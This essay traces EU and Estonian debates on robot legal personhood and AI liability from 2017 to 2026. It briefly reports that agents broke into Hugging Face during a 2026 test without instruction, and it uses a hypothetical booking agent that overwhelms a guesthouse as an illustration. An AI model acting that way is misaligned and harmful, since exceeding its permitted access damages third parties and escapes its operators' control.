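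Their example of a shield is the International Tin Council, which a group of states had set up with its own legal personality. The states used it to try to control the world tin market, and it ran up large debts. When the price collapsed, the Council could not pay. Its creditors turned to the member states, but the contracts were with the Council, and in 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found no rule that made the states answer for its debts.

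Courts can sometimes ignore a legal person and hold the people behind it liable, which lawyers call piercing the veil. Bryson and her co-authors doubt that this would do enough for victims. Judges rarely use the power, and it depends on somebody behind the legal person giving the instructions. A robot might run for years with nobody directing it. This part of the argument has grown stronger since 2017, because programs now do more without supervision.

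A robot may also be unable to pay damages. The law could require its makers to open an account for it, but once the account is empty, a judgment against the robot is worthless. A human who cannot pay may still have to apologise or go to prison, but neither makes much sense for a robot.

Pagallo answered this argument in both of his papers. He thinks governments should find out by experiment whether the law can keep robots accountable. Japan has done so with special zones for testing robots, including one in Tsukuba that dates from 2011. He also warns that nobody may pay under the present rules either, because it can be too hard to tell who did what when many people and programs contribute to a decision. Finally, he argues that robots could be legal persons even if they cannot be held to account. Small children and the Whanganui river in New Zealand are already legal persons.

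That last reply is logically correct but does not help Parliament's proposal. New Zealand gave the river legal personality to protect it. Members considered electronic personality so that robots would make good the damage they cause, which a robot that cannot pay will not do. Insurance and compulsory funds would be a better answer, but they also support the best argument in Nevejans's study, that an insurance scheme, perhaps with a compensation fund, would compensate victims far more effectively than personality. Any money that made the electronic person able to pay could go directly to the victim.

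Pagallo accepts that the risk of liability shields is real, and recommends that lawmakers set aside full legal personhood for the foreseeable future while they test more limited forms of accountability in contracts and business. He and Bryson's group differ mainly over how likely such experiments are to work, and even Bryson's group allows that very careful planning might one day produce ways to hold robots to their duties.

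### Delvaux's answer and one signatory's doubts

Delvaux replied to the letter on 13 April. According to Hansens, in *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human*, she said that Parliament had never meant to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to study the implications of a legal status. She accused the signatories of reading only part of her report, which surprised her because some had apparently contributed to the preparatory work. She herself preferred the resolution's "risk management approach" to a legal status.

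Delvaux was right that the resolution only asked for the option to be studied. Nevejans's call for signatures overstated it as "proposing the adoption of the legal personality of robots". But a request to study an option invites criticism of it, and Delvaux offered little in its defence. In her Leaders League interview, she attributed the idea to Andrea Bertolini, a professor in Pisa, and Alain Bensoussan, a Paris lawyer. They had suggested using an electronic personality to raise a fund for victims when nobody else could be held liable. She told Delcker that Parliament might conclude "that it is not a good idea", and that her main aim had been to start a public debate.

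Not everyone who signed shared the letter's certainty. A legal scholar at Utrecht University explained on the RENFORCE Blog why a seminar there on 28 May had led to another signature. At the seminar, Sybe de Vries had questioned whether the EU has the power to create such legal persons. The treaties let the EU harmonise national laws to support the internal market, but an entirely new civil law regime would be difficult to justify on that basis.

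The Utrecht scholar also doubted that Parliament had defined autonomy well enough for a statute. Its definition requires the ability to take decisions without outside control, but one could say that decisions are taken even in the Game of Life, a simple computer simulation in which squares on a grid switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. It is also unclear how any robot could be free of outside influence, since somebody has to build it. These doubts apply equally to software in 2026, because a law that gives a status to "autonomous" programs has to say which programs qualify.

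The post's author saw "responsibility" and "damage" as bound up with human feelings and values, which a legislature cannot easily transfer to machines, but reached a milder conclusion than the letter. The author thought Parliament should have drafted the request more cautiously and after more thorough studies of robotics, and that people should keep debating whether and how robots might have a legal status. One can hold that view and still support a narrower status later.

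The Commission published its strategy on 25 April 2018, three weeks after the date on the letter. Pagallo noted that the announcement did not mention electronic personhood. It promised guidance on how the existing product liability directive applies to new technology.

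## What did the EU do about AI liability after 2018?

The EU institutions dropped the idea of electronic personality within about three years, with little disagreement. They have found it much harder to agree on who should pay for damage instead. The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024, which covers defective products, including software, but it has never adopted the broader AI liability law that Parliament requested in 2017 and again in 2020.

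The Commission replied to the 2017 resolution on 16 May of that year. Parltrack lists the formal response as SP(2017)310. According to the National Law Review, the Commission announced initiatives that would affect the rules on product liability and product safety, develop certification and insurance schemes for self-driving cars, and fund research.

The AI strategy of April 2018 also left out electronic personality. Maastricht University's blog post *The timeline of e-personhood* described the strategy as a "blocking wall" to further discussion, at least for the time being. The post still favoured a largely symbolic status that would combine the responsibilities of a system's producers and users. An independent group of experts that the Commission set up the following month gave the fullest reasons for rejecting personality.

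### The Expert Group's case against personality

The Commission asked one part of the group to advise on the product liability directive and another to consider how liability law in general should adapt to new technology. The second part published its findings in November 2019 as *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, 2019). The experts found that national laws already gave victims at least basic protection, but that complex systems that learn and change in use could make some justified claims too difficult or expensive to bring. They accepted part of the liability-gap argument but rejected electronic personality as the remedy.

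Their main objection was that an electronic person would need funds before it could pay anyone, and those funds would in effect cap compensation. Experience with companies suggested that victims would then try to get round the cap by suing the people behind the electronic person. If the program were to acquire its own assets, legislators would also have to decide how it could carry out legal transactions.

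The experts gave the example of a self-driving car that is liable in place of its operator. Victims would receive compensation only if someone insured the car or gave it assets, and the experts asked who would do so. If the money ran out, victims would have a strong reason to pursue whoever benefits from the car. If the car could pay victims as much as they would get under existing rules, the experts considered its legal personality "a mere formality".

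This argument does not depend on what machines can do, so it applies to the agents of 2026 as well as it did to the robots of 2019. A legislature can name a responsible company in advance to help victims who cannot tell which of several companies caused an accident. This would help them as much as letting them sue the car, which legal personhood might do even as a formality. For highly automated cars, the experts suggested that the provider that runs the system and enters the car in the national register could be liable, and could pass on the cost of insurance through its fees.

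They limited their conclusion to liability and present needs. For example, they took no position on whether company law might one day let an AI system sit on a board.

### Liability for whoever controls the risk

The experts proposed strict liability for the operator of a risky technology instead of legal personality for the technology itself. They defined the operator as the person who controls the risk and benefits from the operation. A self-driving car may have two operators, the owner who decides when and where it drives and a company that keeps updating its software and maps. The experts would have made the one with more control liable. They observed that as a system becomes more autonomous, the people who shape its algorithms may have more influence over it than the person who switches it on. Greater autonomy could therefore move liability from the user to the provider, rather than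 leave nobody liable, as Members of Parliament had feared in 2017.

The experts wanted to reserve strict liability for technology that can typically cause significant harm, which for the time being meant mainly vehicles, drones and other machines moving in public spaces. If a heavy transport robot left a factory and hit someone on the street, the factory would have to pay even if no one there had been careless. This rule does not suit the travel agent program that overloads a guesthouse's booking system well, because the program is not a physical machine and, as the experts noted, strict liability typically excludes purely financial loss.

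Another of their proposals might help the guesthouse more. They argued that someone who uses autonomous technology in place of a human helper should be liable for it on the same terms as for the helper. Vicarious liability often depends on whether the helper behaved badly, so this approach needs a standard for judging a program's behaviour. The experts would have applied the standard for a human helper until programs outperformed humans, and after that compared the program with others the operator could be expected to use. A human assistant who contacted a guesthouse thousands of times in one night would clearly be careless. Whether the traveller then had to pay would depend on national law, because countries differ on which helpers a person is liable for.

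The experts also wanted producers to build in logging where it was needed to establish what had gone wrong. If the logs were missing, a court would presume the facts they should have helped prove, unless the defendant disproved them.

According to Eurosmart's *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Commission official Dirk Staudenmayer told Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee in January 2020 that the findings were not the Commission's official position and that it did not have one yet.

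### Parliament changes its mind

On 20 October 2020, the European Parliament adopted a resolution by Axel Voss, a German conservative, with a complete draft regulation attached. The vote was 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary. The resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), states that it is "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". Members reasoned that harm from AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system. Even if nobody can trace the harm to a particular human decision, the law can place liability on the people who create, maintain or control the risk.

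The draft regulation went further, stating that any change in the law should start by clarifying that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. Members now wanted legislation to rule out legal personality for AI, an option they had proposed studying in 2017.

The 2020 text also dropped the idea that a "smart robot" needs a body. It covered systems that are "either software-based or embedded in hardware devices", so it would have applied to a travel-booking agent running in a data centre. It divided AI systems into two groups.

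| | High-risk systems on an official list | All other AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's liability | Strict | For fault, which the court presumes |
| Main ways to avoid liability | Showing that an overwhelming outside event (force majeure) caused the harm | The same, or proving due care in choosing, starting, monitoring and updating the system |
| Insurance | Compulsory | No new requirement |
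| Maximum compensation | 2 million euros for death or injury; 1 million for property damage and some economic losses | Set by national law |
| Time limit | 30 years for death or injury; usually 10 for other losses | Set by national law |

The Commission would have reviewed the list at least every six months. Members also wanted strict liability for an unlisted system that repeatedly caused serious harm, so that victims would not have to wait for an update to the list.

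In both groups, the draft barred operators from defending themselves by arguing that the system had acted autonomously. Autonomy therefore does not make liability impossible, because a legislature can refuse to accept it as an excuse. The operator would also owe compensation if someone tampered with an ordinary AI system and could not be found or could not pay.

Parliament's rule for cases with several operators was more generous to victims than the experts' rule. A victim could claim the full amount from any operator without first working out which one had the most control over the risk. The operators would then share the cost according to how much control each had.

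The ceilings are harder to defend. They limited the total paid to everyone harmed by a single operation of a system. If a high-risk robot injured five people who each lost €1 million, they would share €2 million, or €400,000 each. In 2017, members of Parliament had opposed such limits for injuries. The experts had objected to electronic personality partly because it would cap compensation, and Parliament now proposed a cap without creating electronic personality. Victims could still have brought separate claims under a contract or product liability law. Members justified a lower ceiling than the product liability directive's by arguing that theirs covered a single operation, whereas a defect can affect a whole product line.

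Even this plan might have left the guesthouse without compensation. A booking agent would probably not have been on the high-risk list. The court would have presumed that the traveller was at fault, but she might have rebutted this by showing that she chose a suitable agent, kept it updated and monitored it. The provider could have tried the same defence. The draft also covered economic loss only if it resulted from damage to property or from "significant immaterial harm", and it is doubtful whether a day's lost bookings would count.

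### The directive that the Commission proposed

The Commission published its own proposal, the AI Liability Directive, on 28 September 2022. The European Commission's *Liability Rules for Artificial Intelligence* describes the proposal as delivering on Parliament's request, but it did so only in part, because it left out strict liability and compulsory insurance. For claims that do not depend on fault, the Commission relied on the revised product liability rules it proposed at the same time. The proposed directive dealt only with evidence and the burden of proof in non-contractual fault claims, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*.

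Suppose an employer uses an AI system to sort job applications, and it rejects a well-qualified woman. She suspects that the provider trained it on biased data but cannot check. Under the European Commission's *Adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence (AI Liability Directive)* (2022), she would first have asked the provider or the employer for the relevant evidence. If they refused, she could have gone to court with enough facts to make her claim plausible. For a high-risk system such as this one, the court could then have ordered them to hand over the evidence that was necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets. If they disobeyed, the court would have presumed the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

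She would also have needed to connect the breach to her rejection, which can be very hard when nobody can follow how a system reaches its results. If she showed that the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, and that the system's output had caused her loss, the directive would have had the court presume that the breach had influenced the output, as long as this was reasonably likely. The defendant could have rebutted this presumption, for instance by showing that the biased data had no effect on her score. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for the victim to prove the link.

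The European Parliament's summary of the proposal mentions a 2020 survey in which liability was among the top three barriers to European companies' use of AI. Clearer rules might therefore have helped companies as well as victims.

The directive would have helped people who were harmed by somebody's carelessness but could not prove it. A guesthouse harmed without anyone's carelessness would still have had no breach to prove, so the directive would not have closed the alleged liability gap. Closing it would have required something like the strict liability that Parliament wanted for a limited group of systems.

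### Why the Commission withdrew it

Parliament suspended its work on the directive until the EU had adopted the AI Act, its 2024 law on the safety of AI systems. In July 2024 the Commission sent an updated draft of the directive that matched the Act's wording. According to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, the update also increased the responsibility of companies that deploy AI.

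By then the argument was about whether the directive was needed at all. Voss, now in charge of it in Parliament, worried about overlap with the new product liability rules but thought enough loopholes remained to justify going ahead. In September 2024, Parliament's research service recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI, the kind of model most software agents run on. Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* explains that the directive would cover harms, such as discrimination, that product liability law misses. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a timeline of the file, adds that the researchers preferred turning it into a regulation on software liability generally.

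Members of the Legal Affairs Committee disagreed about whether common rules were needed when they discussed the proposal in December 2024. According to Stieffatre in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, Voss argued that companies already had to cope with 27 national liability laws, but he was prepared to drop the directive if it added no value.

On 11 February 2025, the Commission listed the directive among the proposals it intended to withdraw, because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Kroet (2025) reported that Voss, who had only just begun as lead negotiator, called the plan a "strategic mistake". In May, Parliament's Internal Market Committee sided with the Commission. It found the directive premature and unnecessary and asked the Legal Affairs Committee to propose its rejection. The Commission formally withdrew the directive on 6 October. On 3 December,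 the Legal Affairs Committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

The withdrawal has other possible explanations. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* noted that the technology industry had pushed for simpler rules. The announcement also followed a Paris summit where the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised the EU's approach to AI. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) acknowledged that American opposition may have played a part, but noted that the directive was already unlikely to pass. The Commission's own explanation is plausible, since the directive needed approval from both Parliament and national governments, and neither clearly supported it. Outside pressure may still have affected the timing.

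### Calls for a replacement

The Commission reserved the right to make another proposal. In 2025, Voss and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, asked the Commission to include an updated directive in its next package of digital legislation, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*.

That July, Andrea Bertolini's study for the Legal Affairs Committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), recommended a stronger approach, with strict liability for high-risk systems and a single operator responsible to the victim. Bertolini was one of the two lawyers whom Delvaux had credited with the idea of electronic personality. He thought the withdrawal would probably lead to different rules in different countries, but he considered the original directive even worse than no legislation, according to MLex's *Strict liability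 for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025). One weakness of the directive was that it would have changed how victims prove fault while leaving each country to define fault for itself.

In Bertolini's account, summarised in CADE's *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules*, liability was supposed to be the centrepiece of EU policy in 2017, but legislators then turned to preventing harm through the AI Act. The Parliament Magazine op-ed *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* objected that rules on prevention do not establish who is responsible after harm occurs. Benifei, who had helped negotiate the AI Act, made a similar point in October 2026. A regulator can fine a company for breaking the Act, but the victim does not receive the money.

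By that time, members had new reasons to worry about software agents. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that summer. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, repeatedly said at a summit in Dublin in October that the AI Act was enough to address the risks of autonomous agents. The Commission defended the withdrawal again when Parliament debated AI on 22 October. Jozef Síkela, the commissioner who spoke for it, blamed "a big reluctance by the Council" and said the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026).

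Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. But conservatives were divided, and Voss wanted an international inspection regime for AI that would include liability requirements.

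Members disagreed about whether existing law does enough to make companies pay, but neither Soares nor Stanciuc mentions anyone in the debate who wanted to make the agents themselves liable. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted AI companies to be liable in the same way as the maker of an exploding phone charger. She also wanted a new liability act to cover the testing and development of AI. Covering those stages would matter in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, because product liability law is designed for products already on the market, and an agent may cause damage before its provider releases it.

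## What did Estonia propose between 2017 and 2020?

Estonian officials began to discuss a legal status for robots in 2017, the year of the European Parliament's resolution. Their best-known idea was the "robot-agent", a status between legal person and property, which Estonia never enacted. A government taskforce advised against any such status in 2019, and the law on algorithms that the Ministry of Justice planned in 2020 did not cover civil liability.

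### From self-driving cars to a "kratt law"

In June 2017 the Estonian parliament allowed small delivery robots to travel without a human escort at up to 6 kilometres an hour. According to Bloomberg's *Skype's Homeland Grapples With Dilemma of Robot as Legal Person*, the user had to have liability insurance and put contact details on the robot, so that the owner of a damaged bicycle, for example, would know whom to call.

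A report for the Government Office, finished in October 2017, examined what the law would need before highly automated cars could use Estonian roads. Roland Pihlakas, a member of the legal working group that later advised the taskforce, published partly reworded excerpts on liability in *Vastutuse omistamise tehnoloogiate teemaga seonduvad väljavõtted “kratiseaduse” raportist* (2018). The analysis started from the complaint that drivers were liable for the driving even after handing full control to the car.

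One Estonian proposal was a robotics act that would treat a self-driving car as one kind of "intelligent robot". Its proponents did not think every new technology needs a new law, and they wanted to regulate as little as possible and as much as necessary. But they argued that if parliament wrote special rules for cars, it would have to start again with the next machine. Marten Kaevats, the government's digital adviser, made the same argument in Emerging Europe's *Estonia Proposes Bill of Rights and Responsibilities for Robots*, where he called self-driving vehicles "just robots on wheels".

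A year into the debate, opinion leaned towards a general rule on algorithmic liability rather than separate rules for each sector, according to *AI and the Kratt momentum* by Invest in Estonia, the state investment agency. A general rule would cover software agents, whereas a law on cars would not help a guesthouse whose booking system was taken down by a travel agent program. But a general rule takes longer to write because it has to suit products as different as a teddy bear and a lorry. Self-driving cars had started the debate, but in October 2019 the government put off admitting them to traffic on equal terms until it had changed the law on AI in general.

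People called the planned legislation the "kratt law". In Estonian folklore, a kratt is a servant that its master builds from hay or old household items. It comes to life when the devil receives three drops of blood, according to a translator's note in *A Kratt as an Administrative Body* (Pilving and Mikiver, 2020). Siim Sikkut, who ran the government's IT strategy, explained in his foreword to the report by Estonia's AI Taskforce (2019) that the name was chosen because a kratt is powerful and useful but can do harm if nobody watches it.

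### The robot-agent

The 2017 analysts set out four options.

| Option | How the law would treat the robot | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | As neither a thing nor a person, with the rules on either applied as needed | Once its owner had registered it, the robot would gain limited capacity to hold rights, to make transactions, or both |
| 2 | As a thing, in much the same way as an animal | Owners could consent to transactions through the robot |
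| 3 | As something with no legal capacity of its own | A robotics act would define intelligent robots and set out the duties and liability of their makers and keepers |
| 4 | As under existing law | Parliament would amend only the rules on motor vehicles |

The robot-agent in the strict sense is part of option 1. The analysts wanted to treat the robot in some situations as the representative of a human or a company. They based this on the rules for people who cannot manage all their own affairs, and stressed that they were not examining a new kind of legal person.

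Those rules offered three possible ways to limit what a robot could do. Under guardianship, its keeper would act for it in every transaction except those it had permission to make. Under a consent rule, a transaction would be valid if the keeper approved it beforehand or afterwards. Under the third, the "pocket money rule", a parent who gives a child 20 euros need not approve each purchase the child makes with it. Similarly, a traveller could give her booking program 400 euros, and any ticket it bought within that sum would bind her.

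Each version depended on a public register, updated in real time, where an airline could look up the permitted transactions or the spending limit. Without the register, the airline would not know whether it had sold a ticket or was waiting for somebody's approval. Estonia's 2026 agent code bill also links software to the person it acts for but does not create a robot-agent.

The proposal covered more software than the European Parliament's request did. The analysts also wanted a robot to have some physical support, but they accepted indirect support, such as the server that runs a financial program or the microphone and speaker through which people use Apple's assistant Siri. A booking program in a data centre could therefore have qualified if it could learn and adapt. The analysts doubted the comparison with animals because a "thing" in Estonian law is a physical object, so the comparison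 works only if the robot always includes hardware.

The proposed legal status for robot-agents dealt with contracts. It would have let a robot-agent buy a ticket for its keeper, for example, but would not have given accident victims anyone new to sue. Under the ordinary fault rules, a person owes compensation only if they can understand that what they are doing is unlawful. The analysts saw no reason to attribute this ability, or the corresponding ability in criminal law, to robots in the foreseeable future, so a robot-agent could not owe compensation under those rules for damage it caused.

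The analysts relied mostly on existing law for accidents. The person in possession of a car is strictly liable because the car serves that person's purposes, and the analysts thought that whoever has this benefit also bears the risk of automation. Some Estonian lawyers had argued that people would not buy self-driving cars if they had to pay for accidents they could not prevent, and that the law should perhaps exempt them. The analysts disagreed, because compulsory motor insurance already makes such risks acceptable. But they thought that victims would struggle to link a defect to the damage when claiming against manufacturers, because self-driving cars are so complex. A "black box" recorder could help, but lawmakers would have to decide who owned the recordings and when the manufacturer had to hand them over.

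The definition of a car's "operator" fitted this scheme badly. If nobody sat in the driver's seat, the operator could be a person or a robot that had started the autonomous driving. *Isejuhtivad sõidukid & kindlustus* (Turk, 2019), slides for an insurance conference, still defined an operator as a person or an intelligent robot. A robot could therefore have been the operator of a car without being able to pay for an accident, and the law would still have needed to name someone who could pay.

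### What officials told the press

Readers abroad learned about these ideas from interviews, which made the ideas sound closer to becoming law than they were. Kaevats told Emerging Europe that the "first full draft of the law" had come out on 16 October 2017. He was probably referring to the report on self-driving cars, whose final version is dated 15 October and presents alternatives for lawmakers to choose from. In the same article, Maarja Rannama of the Estonian ICT Cluster described the draft more modestly as a basis for pursuing legislation.

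Emerging Europe also wrote that the draft would give "human" liabilities to all bots, from smart refrigerators to stock-trading programs. Kaevats's own description was narrower. He wanted to give every AI "representative rights" so that it could buy and sell for its owner "with all the relevant duties and responsibilities". He did not say whose duties these would be, but if the AI is a representative in the ordinary sense, they are the owner's.

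Sikkut went further, telling Bloomberg that he saw advantages in raising AI to the same legal level as humans and companies, but that the ministry first had to find enough political support. The article does not list the advantages. The reason he gave was that Estonia could be "one of the trail blazers", and he knew of no other government preparing a robotics law. When Emerging Europe asked Kaevats about the country's image, he agreed that the buzz was good for Estonia. These reasons for legislating early would apply equally to a law that only made owners liable.

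The main objection came from the law firm Triniti, which had prepared a legal analysis for the ministry. Triniti warned that giving robots personal rights and responsibilities "goes against Europe's humanist history of law". This is close to the dignity objection in the experts' open letter of 2018. Both are serious arguments against raising AI to the level of humans, as Sikkut had suggested, but much weaker ones against a register entry that lets a program spend 400 euros of its owner's money.

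Later accounts went further than the 2017 analysts, who had expressly declined to examine a new kind of legal person. By 2018, Invest in Estonia was describing "a separate legal status, similar to companies" as the biggest conversation starter in the debate and one of the more future-proof ways to encourage innovation. Emerging Europe had reported that parliament should receive the law by March 2019, while Invest in Estonia gave the date as June 2019. In May 2019, the taskforce recommended a different approach.

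### The kratt report of 2019

The government set up the taskforce in 2018 to plan how Estonia should use AI. The taskforce advised against a new legal status, although its chair, Sikkut, and one of its members, Kaevats, were among the officials who had promoted one in 2017.

Its legal chapter drew on a study that Tallinn University of Technology carried out with the law firm Tehver & Partners from December 2018 to April 2019. Members of the university team summarised the study for Estonian readers in an article in *Kuidas elada koos krattidega?* (Kerikmäe, Minn and Pärgmäe, 2019). They had interviewed companies that built or used kratts, studied Estonian and EU law, and compared countries with similar legal systems.

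The taskforce concluded that legal status for AI "would create illusionary legal certainty and would not solve issues of liability". It also advised against a central register of autonomous systems as premature. In its view, kratts were human tools and would remain so for the foreseeable future. They carry out tasks that humans set and express a human's intention, directly or indirectly, even when given a good deal of freedom. A "super agent" with intentions of its own did not exist, and Kerikmäe and colleagues thought it would not be possible in the near future, so there was no need to regulate it.

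The claim about super agents depends on the technology of 2019. Estonia's public sector had 16 AI systems in use or in testing that May, and none of them made decisions independently. Agents now carry out long tasks by themselves, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company's platform in 2026 without anyone telling them to. The claim about tools holds up better for ordinary products, because the woman who books a trip still sets the task. It is hard to describe thousands of requests to a guesthouse as an expression of her intention, but a legislature can hold her responsible for them whether or not she intended them, which is roughly what the taskforce proposed.

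The university team also advised against a single "kratt act". Katrin Nyman-Metcalf, a law professor who sat on the legal working group, says this was because the issues were too different from one another and much of the technology was too immature for meaningful regulation (Nyman-Metcalf, in *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison*). Kerikmäe and colleagues emphasised that the foundations of Estonian law were sound and that lawmakers could amend existing acts where necessary.

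The central proposal on civil liability was to treat a kratt's actions as those of whoever uses it. For public authorities, the taskforce wanted the law to state this for clarity. An authority could not avoid liability by blaming the kratt's creator or errors in the data. For companies and private individuals, the English report uses equally firm language, but Kerikmäe and colleagues wrote only that such a rule was worth considering.

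When a program has chosen its own steps, this rule would help by settling whose act caused the damage, though not always who pays for it. The guesthouse could treat the flood of requests as the traveller's own act, but she could still try to prove under the ordinary fault rules that she was not to blame.

For riskier uses, the taskforce suggested that people who benefit from self-learning software should bear the risk of its errors, even if nobody could predict them. The user would pay even if not at fault, and might then recover part of the money from the developer or manufacturer. Voluntary or compulsory insurance could cover the cost.

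The taskforce nevertheless saw no immediate need for a special rule that would classify kratts as a "major source of danger" and make their users strictly liable. Kerikmäe and colleagues noted that lawyers had applied this concept to nuclear power plants and main electrical switchboards, for example, and that software is not generally dangerous in the same way. The taskforce preferred to let judges decide case by case, with medical applications and service robots as the most likely candidates. This is a reasonable way to avoid burdening harmless programs, but it leaves victims and insurers unsure of the rule until a case has gone to court. Lahe found that Estonian judges had also been reluctant to extend strict liability to new things.

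**Criminal liability.** Under Estonian law, a person can commit a crime by using someone else as an instrument, for example by tricking a courier into carrying stolen goods. The instrument had to be a human, but Kerikmäe and colleagues wanted kratts to count as well. They expected this to solve most of the difficulty in attributing a kratt's act to a person or company. If a company used the kratt, both the company and the manager or other responsible person with the most direct control over its use would be liable for the act. The taskforce also wanted to make it an offence to create a kratt that endangers property or the environment.

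The proposal fits the case of a thief who sends a program to empty bank accounts. It is harder to apply if the program learns to do this by itself and nobody wanted the result. The experts had discussed this problem, a kratt that teaches itself bad things, as a central question of criminal law.

On product safety, the taskforce wanted to review the burden of proof because a consumer might find it technically impossible to prove what had gone wrong inside a kratt. It also pointed to a defence that lets manufacturers escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the science available when the product went on sale. EU countries could remove this defence, and five had done so at least in part. A maker of software that changes through learning might rely on it often. The taskforce did not recommend abolishing it in Estonia, and Kerikmäe and colleagues advised waiting for the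 Commission's work on product liability.

### The Ministry of Justice's plan of 2020

The government's AI action plan of July 2019 assigned the Ministry of Justice to draft the necessary legal changes. Pilving and Mikiver, a Supreme Court judge and a ministry adviser, mention a plan to put a bill before parliament by June 2020. That August, the ministry (Justiitsministeerium) published a statement of legislative intent, *Algoritmiliste süsteemide mõjude reguleerimise väljatöötamise kavatsus* (2020), a type of document that explains what a ministry wants to regulate and asks for comments before anyone drafts a bill. Mikiver was the contact official.

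Discussion in Estonia mostly concerned the benefits of AI, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020). The ministry concentrated on fundamental rights and on failures abroad. In Sweden, a faulty algorithm had stopped payments to 70,000 unemployed people. In Spain, 500,000 people had missed out on help with their electricity bills after an algorithm made the decision. Both simple programs and programs that learn can do this kind of harm, so the ministry wanted to cover "algorithmic systems" of both types. It admitted that it had no evidence of widespread violations in Estonia and was acting against future risks.

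The ministry proposed a new, separate act, despite the advice of the previous year. Its reason was practical. The laws on public administration do not bind private companies, and data protection law does not deal with equal treatment or protect data about companies. The outline contained these main duties:

- Everyone using an algorithmic system would have to keep it lawful at all times and respect fundamental rights.
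- People would have to be told in advance when they were dealing with a humanlike chatbot.
- Users of high-risk systems would have to assess the effects on fundamental rights in writing, explain the logic behind decisions, keep certain records and maintain human oversight.
- A state authority would supervise the rules and handle complaints, and the ministry would consider penalties.

By human oversight, the ministry meant risk management and periodic checks that a learning system had not started to break the law. Nobody would have to approve every decision. Systems with little effect on people would be exempt from most of the duties, much as a toy drone that flies a few metres indoors does not need supervision by the aviation authority.

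None of this would have given a robot legal status or established whom a victim could sue. The Ministry of Justice acknowledged that AI raised questions of civil liability, but it left them for separate analysis because the EU was likely to take them up. The ministry planned to consult on a draft act in the first half of 2021 and expected it to take effect in 2022.

According to Nyman-Metcalf, the Estonian government gave up the idea of a general national law after the Commission announced its own AI regulation in 2021, and worked on the EU's law instead. She does not name the ministry's statement, but its planned act fits her description. The decision made sense for the duties in the outline, because the ministry had warned that separate Estonian requirements could fragment the EU market, and the AI Act now imposes similar duties across the Union. It worked less well for civil liability,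 because the EU directive meant to help victims prove fault never became law.

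## What would Estonia's 2026 agent code change?

Estonia returned to software agents in June 2026, when Eesti.ai, an advisory board that Prime Minister Kristen Michal had set up, proposed official digital identities for AI agents, or "AI ID codes". Michal approved the idea, and by November it had become a bill that would let people register an agent code, an identifier that links a person to software acting for that person. The code would make it easier to find out whose agent did something. Going by the descriptions published so far, the bill would not make the agent a legal person or settle who pays for damage.

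### Did Estonia plan to give bots legal rights?

Michal posted the news on X on 16 June, according to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026). The Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), a fuller statement published the next day, starts with a practical problem. A woman who wants an AI assistant to prepare her tax return may have to give it her own login, which also opens all her other online state services. The government wanted her to be able to limit the agent to, for example, viewing data, preparing a document, or making payments up to a set amount.

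The June plan covered companies and other organisations as well as individuals. Michal said it must be clear who acts for whom, with what rights, "and who is ultimately responsible". But the statement gives no start date or rule on compensation. *Estonia aims to be first to give AI agents official digital IDs*, published by ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication for lawyers and security specialists, raised the question of who is "on the hook" when an AI agent makes a mistake.

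Some press coverage greatly overstated the plan. Bloomberg's headline was "Estonia to grant AI bots legal rights with personal ID numbers". Tiit Riisalo, a former minister, wrote in an Estonian newspaper that the country was preparing to create the world's first official non-human member of society. Gizmodo's *Estonia Is Giving AI Agents ‘Personal Identification Codes’* reported that every agent would get a code. Euronews' headline, *Estonia creates AI ‘ID codes’ to govern autonomous agents* (2026), used the present tense five months before the cabinet had a bill to approve.

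Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, thought nearly all of the coverage had missed the point. According to *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026), Estonia wanted to extend its existing system for acting on someone else's behalf and was not "(now)" aiming to give agents new rights or legal personhood. Ilves was giving his personal view, not the government's, and his "now" does not rule out a different aim later.

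Ilves is right about the legal rights. An accountant who files a company's taxes has the power to act for the company, but any refund belongs to the company. An agent with permission to spend 400 euros does not own the money, and nobody could sue the agent for it, so it would lack the elements of legal personality that matter to a victim. But the government invited the misunderstanding. It promised digital identities "for AI agents" in its own headline, and Michal called the code an "AI personal identification code", after the number that every Estonian resident has.

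### From several agents to one code per person

Liina Vahtras, the minister of economic affairs and industry, took charge of the bill. She previously ran e-Residency, the programme that gives foreigners an Estonian digital identity. She wanted to move quickly, and the consultation lasted only 12 days, according to the Russian-language business paper Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026).

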